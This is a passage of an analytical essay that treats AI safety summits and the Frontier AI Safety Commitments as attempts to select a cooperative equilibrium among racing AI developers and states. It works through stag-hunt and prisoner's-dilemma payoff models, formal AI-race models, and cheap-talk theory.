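# AI safety summits and frontier AI commitments as attempts at equilibrium selection

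## The summits, the commitments and the idea of choosing between equilibria

The AI safety summits are international meetings where governments and AI companies discuss the risks and uses of advanced AI. The British government held the first in November 2023. The summits led to a set of voluntary promises by companies, most importantly the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 (the Frontier Commitments), and to a network of government institutes that test AI models. The early meetings dealt mostly with frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable existing models. None of the summits has produced a binding treaty.

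Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers one account of what such meetings could achieve without any power to enforce. Restraint here means holding back the development or deployment of a frontier model until its developer can keep the model's severe risks below a stated limit. A developer may be willing to practise restraint only if it expects its rivals to do the same. If it expects them to race (to develop or deploy without that condition, for fear of falling behind or in hope of getting ahead), it will race too. The same companies, with the same interests, could therefore end up either all practising restraint or all racing, and a public event that changes what they expect of one another might decide which.

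### From Bletchley to Geneva

The United Kingdom hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI. A smaller group, without China, also agreed with leading developers that states should test the next generation of models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

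South Korea and the United Kingdom held the second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier Commitments there, and the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) emphasized that they included Zhipu AI of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. The law firm Freshfields lists two main results from the governments: ten countries and the EU agreed to set up a network of AI safety institutes, and 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out at what point a model's capabilities could pose severe risks.

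The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted that network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The network's ten initial members (nine countries and the EU) adopted a joint mission statement and presented their first joint test, which they had run on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (NIST, *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*, 2024).

France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit. "Trust, safety and security" was one of the programme's five strands. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists the others as public goods, the labour market, culture and global governance. China signed the summit's closing statement, but the United States and Britain declined to sign it.

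India followed with the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The Indian government said 91 countries and organisations backed the closing declaration, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The United States and China both endorsed it, though Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the text. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that frontier developers and Indian firms signed two voluntary commitments separate from the declaration.

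The next summit is due to take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, dates the Swiss government announced in July 2026 (La Télé, *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève*, 2026). Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust" (Swiss Federal Council, *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). The series has hosts through 2028 but still no permanent secretariat. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), Velasco, Schuler and colleagues complain that each host sets its own agenda. The summits' names support this complaint, since they refer to safety at Bletchley, action in Paris and impact in New Delhi.

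### Two games that look alike

In this game theory model, the players are two developers, A and B, who each choose between restraint and racing. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for a player, counting everything, including profit, prestige and the chance of a catastrophe. Each cell of the table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
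| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The numbers are invented, and only their order determines which outcomes are equilibria. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. If both developers restrain, each gets 4 and would get 3 by switching to racing, so neither switches. If both race, each gets 2 and would get 0 by restraining alone, so again neither switches. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, even though both developers prefer mutual restraint. The two outcomes in which only one developer restrains are not equilibria, because the one restraining would gain by racing (2 instead of 0) and the one racing would gain by restraining (4 instead of 3).

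A coordination game has several equilibria, and its players do best by matching their choices. This particular kind is known as an assurance game or stag hunt, after a story in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* about hunters who can bring down a stag only if everyone keeps to his post, while any of them can catch a hare alone. *Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt* (Avramopoulos, 2016) uses the game to explain why the internet's routing system has stayed open to attack. A network operator that adopts a secure protocol alone bears the cost and gets no extra security, while the benefits rise quickly once others adopt it too, so each operator waits. Economists call it a coordination failure when players settle in the worse equilibrium like this.

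If the lone racer gets 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the first developer to reach some capability takes the whole market, A does better by racing whether B restrains (5 against 4) or races (2 against 0). The same is true for B, so joint restraint is no longer an equilibrium, although both developers would still prefer 4 each to the 2 each that they end up with. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which a developer races even if it fully trusts its rival to restrain. A summit that changes only expectations can therefore help in the stag hunt, where a developer that trusts its rival restrains. In the prisoner's dilemma, it also needs something that changes the payoff from racing, such as a law, inspections or the prospect of retaliation later.

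The literature is split on the empirical question of which game AI developers are in. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of game-theoretic scenarios for testing language models, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. In one scenario, a defence minister negotiating limits on autonomous weapons does best by speeding ahead while the rival state keeps to the limits. If that division is right, a single signature on the Frontier Commitments covered actions from both games, because testing models and publishing a policy are safe practices, while stopping work on a model is a move in a capability race.

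Shared danger could hold the lone racer's payoff down to 3. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes such a case. Two firms each choose a speed between pausing and racing at full speed. Once the leading firm's capability outruns safety, a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits, including any that a firm gained by racing alone.

The developers' public statements don't settle which game they are in. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. If they were sincere, they prefer joint restraint to joint racing, but that is true in both games, where joint restraint gets 4 and joint racing gets 2. The endorsements don't show whether a lone racer would get 3 or 5, which determines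 whether racing alone is better than joint restraint. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) doubts that coordination is as hard as people suppose, and points out that four of the people apparently caught up in the race say AI poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity.

### Why a meeting might matter

If the lone racer gets 3, either joint outcome can last, and the payoffs alone do not determine which one occurs. Avramopoulos calls predicting the outcome of a stag hunt a notoriously hard problem. Equilibrium selection is whatever leads players to one equilibrium when several are possible.

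The economist Thomas Schelling described one way players can settle on the same equilibrium in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where they would go to meet somebody in New York City if the two had not agreed on a place and could not communicate. Any of the city's thousands of spots would work if both chose it. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. When he gave them the date but not the hour, nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such an outcome a focal point, meaning one that players expect each other to choose because it stands out. Nobody has to enforce it. What stands out depends on the players' shared background. Many of Schelling's respondents lived around New Haven, Connecticut, where the trains to New York run to Grand Central.

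The New York example fits AI only in part. Two people who miss each other there lose about the same wherever they waited, but a developer that restrains itself alone gets 0 while its rival gets 3. The prominence of joint restraint has to outweigh that risk. With the payoffs in the table, a developer must think its rival is at least two-thirds likely to show restraint (the critical belief) before its own restraint is worthwhile.

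Confidence of that kind also depends on what each developer thinks the other thinks. Suppose two companies, A and B, write privately to the British government, each offering to hold back if the other will. Neither knows that the other is willing. If an official then tells A in confidence about B's letter, A learns that B is willing but cannot tell whether B knows the same about A. If B doubts A, it might race, which gives A a reason to race as well. Signing the same document in front of each other removes this doubt by making their willingness common knowledge, meaning that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. A ceremony with sixteen company names on one document is a fairly easy way to create such common knowledge.

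A public promise can still be insincere, however. Game theorists use the term cheap talk for a message that binds no one and that the sender loses nothing by sending. The Frontier Commitments come close to this because they are voluntary, and the full text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lets companies change their approach later if they publish their reasons. They are not purely cheap talk, since a company that signs and then races risks embarrassment. Avramopoulos proposes two stronger remedies for a stag hunt. One is an outside insurer that covers the losses of players who cooperate when too few others do, and the other is an election that makes players' voluntary commitments enforceable. The Frontier Commitments neither insure a developer that holds back alone nor penalize one that breaks its word, so they could work as a coordination device only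 through developers' expectations of one another.

### What restraint meant for companies and for states

Companies and states are both players, and "restraint" meant different things for each. A company that signed at Seoul agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, to keep developing and deploying a model only if it judged that the remaining risks would stay below them, and in the extreme case "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". It also agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, explaining how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them.

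But each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", so two companies could both keep the promise and behave quite differently. This weakens the promise as a focal point, because a focal point works best when everyone can see what counts as meeting it. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve frameworks, found their commitments vague enough that outsiders could hardly predict a company's decisions or determine whether it had kept its word.

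Governments attended these meetings as overseers of developers, so their restraint was indirect. It meant testing models, setting rules for the companies under their jurisdiction, and giving up any advantage they might gain from leaving those companies alone. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories resolved to build "respective risk-based policies", which could differ with national circumstances. Some participants at Bletchley suggested that developers should, in certain circumstances, have to prove a model safe before deploying it, but the meeting left that idea for later summits. The Seoul agreement on thresholds was a plan to find a limit. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* still treats defining the thresholds, and agreeing what to do when a model reaches them, as work states have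 yet to do. Neither the Declaration nor the Seoul agreement obliged a government to halt a particular model.

The two games affect each other. A company in California might trust its American rivals but race anyway because it doubts that developers in China will hold back. The Chinese government signed the Bletchley Declaration but not the Seoul Declaration, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) records, and Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company among the first sixteen signatories of the Frontier Commitments. Likewise, a government may be ready to bind its own companies but hesitate because another government will not do the same. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) argues that there is a fundamental misalignment among the main players at the frontier, which better-designed summits and clearer principles will not fix on their own. In the table's terms, this comes close to claiming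 that the lone racer's number is 5 for states.

### The thesis and where it comes from

The thesis to test has three parts: the summits tried to make restraint focal by giving developers and governments a shared public picture of what it would look like; they led at least some players to think that others were more likely to show restraint; and those expectations were fragile and gave way as competition intensified and governments changed course.

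Any of the three parts could be false. The summits may have served entirely different purposes. Companies may have adopted safety frameworks for their own reasons. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had theirs before the Seoul summit, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* presents the Frontier Commitments as drawing on them. The third part depends on the second, because an expectation has to form before it can break down.

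The organisers did not describe their work as choosing between equilibria. The British government set five objectives for Bletchley: a shared understanding of the risks, a process for international collaboration, measures for individual organisations to take, joint research, and a demonstration of the good that safe AI could do. None is about what rival developers expect of one another. Some reactions at Seoul came closer to that idea. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, welcomed the Frontier Commitments as a precedent for global standards. Beth Barnes of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, called it vital to get international agreement on the "red lines" beyond which development would be unacceptably dangerous without adequate safeguards. A line that everyone recognises is a good candidate for a focal point. However, a standard can also spread because regulators or customers ask for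 it, even if no developer considers what its rivals intend to do.

Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) come closest to this reading among analysts in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, the memo that the 2026 briefing updates. Drawing on a workshop with organisers of the earlier summits, they say that the regular schedule kept companies and governments accountable, and that the presence of heads of state gave safety teams inside the companies more influence. Writing just before Paris, they also warned that political attention could wane and the focus drift. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* credits Britain with wanting a dialogue that could rise above commercial and strategic competition, and values China's signature at Bletchley because it established a common language. After Seoul, Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* said success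 depended on whether the process could stay focused on safety. After Paris, RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* described deep fractures instead of the growing consensus that was intended.

These accounts are about momentum, accountability and consensus. Explaining them in terms of equilibria is an interpretation, and it leads to a prediction that the simpler explanation does not. If the summits worked by coordinating expectations, a company's restraint should weaken when it learns that a rival has stopped holding back, whereas if they merely spread good practice, a company that has learned to test its models should keep doing so whatever its competitors do.

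## Formal models of the AI race and the number of stable outcomes

A summit can select an equilibrium only if there is more than one. The number of equilibria in the payoff table depended on an invented payoff, since joint restraint was stable if a lone racer got 3 and unstable if it got 5. Several researchers have built models that derive this payoff from other quantities, such as the value of winning and the danger of a catastrophe. Most of these models have two stable outcomes under some conditions and one under others.

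### Four regions in one model

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that could each build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. Each state chooses once, either to pause for the sake of safety (a form of restraint) or to race. Four quantities determine which choice is better:

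- The capability gap, Δ, is the lead of the stronger state (the frontrunner) over the weaker one (the laggard). At parity it is zero.
- The winner's advantage, W, is what a state loses if its rival wins safely. At W = 1 the winner takes everything, and at W = 0 the loser does just as well.
- The cost of lost control, C, is how bad a catastrophe would be for both states, with a safe win counted as 1. If C is 5, catastrophe is five times as bad as winning is good.
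- Technological uncertainty, σ, stands for doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. In the formulas it acts as noise. When it is low, even a small lead almost guarantees victory.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of what it built, while a state that wins after pausing has none. The 15% is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, which don't give that figure directly. In one survey of more than 2,700 people, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on this scale. The same 0.15 also sets how much speed a state gains by racing, so raising the risk in the model also raises the incentive to race.

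If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is 50% when the states are equal. With σ at 0.1, a state that races while an equal rival pauses wins 82% of the time. The table below applies the paper's formulas to two equal states when the winner takes everything. It shows one state's expected payoff in each situation and its critical belief.

| Cost of lost control | Both pause | It races alone | It pauses alone | Both race | Critical belief |
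|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | none is high enough |
| C = 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.06 | 0.13 | 79% |
| C = 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 | 20% |
| C = 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | pausing always pays |

At C = 1 each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer a joint pause to a joint race. Roussel and colleagues call the region where joint racing is the only stable outcome "preemption", and it includes the prisoner's dilemma. At C = 2 and C = 5 each state does better by matching the other, which is the coordination game, and they call this region "trust". At C = 10 a state does better by pausing even if its rival races, so both pause ("safe harmony").

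In general, a state should answer a pause with a pause if C exceeds (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × r − 1, where r is the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. It should pause even against a racing rival if C exceeds (0.85W/0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × r − 1. For the equal states in the table, these thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9, and mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable when C is between them.

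The fourth region, "subversion", occurs only when the gap is large. Suppose the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner pauses because it will probably win anyway and fears a catastrophe. The laggard races because that is its best chance of overtaking. This is again the only stable outcome.

Roussel and colleagues describe preemption as dominant near parity, where the temptation to cut corners peaks. Racing while a rival pauses raises an equal's chance of winning from 50% to 82%, but a frontrunner that already has an 88% chance gains only nine points. But under their formulas, parity also makes a joint pause stable sooner. At exact parity, racing is the only stable outcome until C, the harm from catastrophe, exceeds 1.6. That threshold rises to 2.8 when the frontrunner has a 73% chance, because the laggard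 is harder to persuade to pause. Parity does keep joint racing stable up to C = 8.9, compared with 4.3 for the 73% frontrunner, but a joint pause is stable over most of that range too. The trust region, where both outcomes are stable, is therefore widest at parity, and it disappears once the frontrunner's chance passes about 79%. A close race gives a summit the most room to select an equilibrium, provided that governments think catastrophe is bad enough.

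A summit could work by equilibrium selection only in the trust region, where diplomacy and signals of intent could tip both states into pausing. Under preemption, promises alone would fail, and a summit would have to change one of the four quantities. For example, an agreement to share the benefits of superintelligence would lower W, and cutting W from 1 to 0.7 lowers the value of C at which a joint pause between equals becomes stable from 1.6 to 0.8. The same offer could win over the laggard under subversion, where the frontrunner needs no persuading. In safe harmony, both states would pause without meeting, so a summit could look successful without having changed anything.

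### Where a second equilibrium comes from

The older, much-cited model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) has no trust region. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each picks a safety level s anywhere between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

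If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, there is a single symmetric equilibrium, in which every team chooses safety level s = μ/(en), or full safety if this exceeds 1. Here n is the number of teams, e is their enmity (how much each minds a rival's success) and μ is how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε/n to the risk of disaster. There is only one equilibrium because the gain from the cut outweighs the added risk whenever safety is above this level, so all the teams cut corners. They become more careful when safety is below it, since a winner is then more likely to cause a disaster and winning is worth less.

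With both e and μ at 1, the chance of disaster at equilibrium is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. A summit can't select among equilibria here because there is only one, but it could still reduce the risk. Halving the enmity between the two teams removes the risk entirely, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. They also find that if each of the two teams learns its own capability, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds. A summit that got developers to compare their progress could therefore make things worse in this model.

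Roussel and colleagues get their two extra regions by changing two assumptions in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In their version, states can only pause or race, so neither can choose to be slightly less safe than the other. They also allow a catastrophe to be far worse than losing everything to a rival, whereas Armstrong and colleagues give a catastrophe a payoff of zero, the same as a rival's win at maximum enmity.

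*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), by researchers at the American policy research organisation RAND, models a race between two countries. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to reach artificial general intelligence (AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks) gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

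A country that accelerates against a cautious rival gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) but incurs the danger c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c, and a coordination game if c is larger. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25, the gain is 20, so the type of game depends on whether the countries put the danger above or below 20.

Joint acceleration is stable in either case because both countries bear the whole of c as soon as one accelerates, so joining a rival that is already racing adds no danger. The RAND model therefore has no region like safe harmony. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second racer made catastrophe more likely.

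They also let the countries choose again each round until artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. A country can then punish a rival's acceleration by accelerating permanently. This threat can sustain joint caution as a second equilibrium even when a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, provided that AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and that, until it does, joint caution gives the countries higher payoffs than joint acceleration. The threat weakens as the countries come to expect AGI soon.

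In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) derive two equilibria from an assumption made by people who want the United States to win a race to superintelligence, that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. They argue that a technology this powerful would also give rivals a reason to attack before it was finished, make any loss of control catastrophic, and give the few people in charge of it the means to overthrow their own government. A state that believed all this would rather nobody built superintelligence than build it alone, and that preference makes the race a trust dilemma (their name for a stag hunt).

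How much trust such a state would need is far less clear. In Katzke and Futerman's payoff table, joint cooperation is worth 10 and joint defection 1. If the table is read in the order their argument requires, a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. But in an example from the same paper, the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise, which would be equally bad. The United States therefore builds, and would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect, which follows from the first set of numbers but not from the second.

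These are all models of states or unnamed teams, and each player makes a single decision or follows a simple rule. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows that profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any moment may also have one or two stable outcomes. Suppose a firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability advances and shrink at rate β as its rival's does, while safety advances at a fraction g of full racing speed. Of the two patterns, racing and pacing (keeping level with safety), only racing can last if the disaster rate (adjusted for the way risk builds up during a race) is below (1 − g)(α − β). Only pacing can last if the rate is above (1 − g)α, and either can last if it is between these two values.

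The two limits differ because a firm avoids the harm from its rival's progress only if both slow down. In one example from the middle region, a leader whose rival is determined to race earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races at once. Both firms would earn more by pacing together, but neither can bring that about by slowing down first. Faster safety research lowers both limits, so a summit that sped up this research would make pacing easier even if no one made any commitments.

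### Changing the game or selecting within it

In these models, a summit could also work by convincing governments that the danger is greater than they thought. For two equal states in the first model, a joint pause becomes stable if C rises above 1.6, and joint racing stops being stable if C rises above 8.9. Convincing governments in this way changes the payoffs of the game, whereas equilibrium selection changes only what each side expects of the other.

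Roussel and colleagues lean towards the first account. They treat the Bletchley Declaration, the new safety institutes and the network agreed at Seoul, along with the open letters and opinion polls of 2023, as signs that states increasingly fear losing control of AI. If so, the summits reflect a change in the game and perhaps contribute to it. However, their list of summits ends with Seoul and so omits Paris, where the United States and Britain refused to sign. If signing at Bletchley is evidence of rising fear, these refusals should be evidence of the opposite, unless signatures are a poor measure of fear.

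A private scientific briefing can change the game by teaching a government about a danger, and the government may grow more cautious without knowing what anyone else heard. Equilibrium selection, however, requires common knowledge, which a public event can create. The British organisers' first aim at Bletchley, a shared understanding of the risks, fits a change of game at least as well as it fits selection.

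Changing beliefs about danger can also make equilibrium selection easier. In the RAND model, restraint is at least as good as accelerating when the probability that the rival shows restraint is at least the gain from accelerating divided by the danger, c. If the gain is 20, a government must be at least 80% confident of its rival's restraint when the danger is 25, but only 50% confident when it is 40. A summit that raised governments' estimates of the danger from 25 to 40 would therefore make joint restraint much easier to reach, even though there would still be two equilibria. This works only if both governments change their minds and each knows that the other has. Abraham and colleagues assume that the two governments see the danger alike.

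Trust can also change the number of stable outcomes. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that would each stop if the other did, but fear that the other may be a "crazy type" that never stops. Stopping is final, and the rival learns of it only after a delay. With little trust, both firms race until disaster strikes. With a middling amount, stopping at once and racing to ruin are both equilibria. With a lot of trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. In one illustrative setting, the middle range runs from about a 9% to a 17% believed chance that the rival is rational. The narrowness of this range matters more than the percentages themselves, which are low because the example assumes a very high disaster rate. When trust is below the range, racing is the only equilibrium, so a summit has to build trust before it can help firms select a different one.

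### The objection that states are in a prisoner's dilemma

Many people who favour racing think no declaration can help, because each state gains by racing whatever its rival does. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* argued for an American lead, called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful", as quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Roussel and colleagues cite a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. That warning doesn't establish a prisoner's dilemma, because pausing alone is also the worst outcome in a stag hunt. The objection to declarations holds only if a state would race even when it was sure that its rival had stopped.

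The standard reply is that a high enough chance of catastrophe makes this further claim false. In the LessWrong post's simple model, a state that builds superintelligence alone either wins or destroys everyone. The state prefers a joint pause once the chance of doom passes 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, or 1% if it is 99 times as bad. According to the post, Amodei and Musk have both put the probability of doom at 10% or more.

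The arithmetic is sound, but the ratio of nine is a guess about what leaders value. One commenter on the post pointed out that a leader might see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever, which would make winning worth a great deal of risk. Leaders may also be harmed differently from the people they represent. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American governing party is always playing a second game to win the next election, which can favour choices that are bad for the country in the long run.

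Competition can also make firms race against their own interests. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms race above a critical market size even though they know that reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. The reply to the objection shows that states could be in a coordination game, given beliefs that some leaders profess, but it doesn't show that they are in one. That depends on perceived losses, which nobody has measured.

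### Coordination among a few company leaders

Grace sets the abstract game aside and asks what would stop Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei from agreeing to pause. They are rich, powerful and well connected, and she expects they could work out verification and win over the other people they needed. She includes China's leader among those people and asks why he should be impossible to reach or bargain with.

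Some evidence suggests that at least two of the four want what she describes. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Fudenberg and Koh quote his answer, "I think so", and report that Amodei agreed. This is better evidence of which game they are in than the statements of September 2026, because the question was about what he would favour if his rivals had already agreed to hold back. Still, the answers committed neither of them to anything, and advocating a pause is easier than carrying one out.

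One reply to Grace's post is that Anthropic might have so little trust in Musk's company xAI to build a safe superintelligence that it would accept a 50% risk of its own failure in order to keep xAI from winning. That explains why Anthropic would race if xAI is racing, but it gives Anthropic no reason to race if xAI has stopped, so joint restraint could still be stable.

A better answer in the same discussion is that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis depend on other people for their power, and may keep it only while their companies make progress. Even Musk, who owns more of what he runs, needs outside capital. So a leader who sincerely prefers a joint pause may be unable to deliver one, and the payoffs to investors and parent companies also matter. Grace could fairly respond that nobody seems to have tested how those backers would react to a pause that covered every competitor.

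Her argument rules out a lack of communication as the explanation for the race, because if the four were in a stag hunt and trusted each other, a conference call would be enough to end it. Amodei's explanation at Davos was that it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Players in a stag hunt don't need enforcement once each is sure that the others have stopped, so either he suspects that somebody would gain by cheating or he doubts that anyone could tell whether the others had stopped. Role-playing exercises suggest that the second worry is reasonable. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions in which participants played governments and AI companies. Even when the players had agreed to slow down and concentrate on safety, they found it difficult to trust one another, and deception was common.

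## When a declaration can change what players expect

Suppose the developers are in the coordination game, where each gets 4 if both show restraint and 2 if both race, and if only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A declaration that nobody enforces does not change these payoffs. It can change a developer's choice only by moving that developer's estimate of how likely its rival is to show restraint across a threshold.

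### How confident a developer must be

Let p be the probability a developer assigns to its rival showing restraint. The developer's expected payoff is 4p from restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p) from racing. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ 3p + 2(1 − p), so the critical belief is p = 2/3. A declaration therefore changes the developer's choice if it raises p from 60% to 70%, but not if it raises p from 30% to 60%.

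The condition is harder to meet with more players, such as the sixteen companies that signed the Frontier Commitments. In the harshest case, a single company that races removes the benefit for everyone who holds back. Each signatory then needs to see at least a two-thirds chance that all fifteen others will hold back. If it thinks each will do so independently with probability q, it needs q¹⁵ ≥ 2/3, so q must be at least about 0.973. If q is 0.9, the chance that all fifteen hold back is only 21%. In a group of six, the condition is q⁵ ≥ 2/3, or q of at least about 0.922. If restraint is worthwhile whenever at least twelve of the fifteen others hold back, q needs to be only a little above 0.8.

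Doubts about different companies are probably correlated, because some events would affect them all. If one event would set all fifteen racing and nothing else would set any of them racing, the chance that they all hold back equals the chance that any given company does, so a two-thirds chance for each company is enough however large the group. If there is instead a 10% chance of a shock that sets everyone racing, such as a change of policy in Washington, and there are also separate doubts about each company, then each has to be about 88% likely to hold back overall, compared with 97% if all the doubts were independent. Correlated doubts make joint restraint easier to reach, but they also mean that one piece of news can end it everywhere. If the chance of the shock exceeds one third, confidence in the individual companies cannot make up for it.

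Racing also has an advantage when a developer knows nothing about its rival. If the developer treats the rival's two choices as equally likely, its average payoff is 2.5 from racing and 2 from restraint. Game theorists call racing risk-dominant because it does better under this assumption, and joint restraint payoff-dominant because both players prefer it. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who tried to devise a rule that would pick one equilibrium in every game, gave weight to both criteria in 1988. Charness (2000) reports in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* that by 1995 Harsanyi had decided to use risk dominance alone.

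In a symmetric game with two players, restraint is risk-dominant if its critical belief is below one half. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the critical belief for two equal states drops below one half as the harm from lost control rises from 2 to 5. At the lower value, a summit has to overcome a bias towards racing, but at the higher one, states that know nothing about each other would do better by pausing even without a summit.

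### Aumann's objection and the replies to it

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that talk may be useless even in a stag hunt. In his example, two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. A lone stag hunter gets nothing, and a lone rabbit hunter gets 8 because nobody else is hunting rabbits. A hunter who plans to hunt rabbits therefore wants the other to hunt stag, and will promise to hunt stag to encourage this. A hunter who plans to hunt stag will make the same promise. In a passage that Charness quotes, Aumann concludes that the agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do".

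The developers' payoffs have the same feature, since a developer that races gets 3 if its rival restrains and 2 if its rival races. A company that secretly planned to race would have as much reason to sign the Frontier Commitments as one that planned to keep them. On this argument, the sixteen companies would have signed whether or not they were sincere.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, distinguish two properties of a promise. It is self-committing if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. When two friends are choosing between equally good restaurants, "I'm going to the second one" has both properties. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate has neither. In a stag hunt, a promise of restraint is self-committing but not self-signalling.

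Farrell and Rabin accept the force of Aumann's argument but suspect that talk would help a good deal in getting the hunters to hunt the stag. They compare the situation to price-fixing. A firm that invites a competitor to cut output would like the competitor to do so whether or not it means to cut its own, so the invitation is not self-signalling. Antitrust law nevertheless discourages such conversations, and Farrell and Rabin think experience supports the law. This is a judgement about how people treat ordinary language, and they don't present it as a proof. They note that ignoring cheap talk altogether is always consistent with rational behaviour, but consider this absurd when people share a language and the speaker has no reason to lie.

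Whether Aumann's argument applies may depend on when a player chooses its move. Farrell suggested in 1988 that the argument is compelling if the player chooses its move before its message, but much less clear if the message comes first. Charness later tested this difference in the laboratory. A company that had settled its release plans before the Seoul summit fits Aumann's case well. A company that signed while still undecided might reason that its rivals probably believed it and would therefore hold back, and that it should do the same.

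*Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk* (Baliga and Morris 2002) gives a case where the objection holds without any assumption about how people interpret language. Two firms decide whether to invest. Investing costs 90, and each firm gets 100 back only if both invest. But there is a one-in-five chance that the first firm's cost is 110, in which case it will never invest. The second firm therefore has a 0.8 chance of gaining 10 and a 0.2 chance of losing 90, an average loss of 10, so it stays out.

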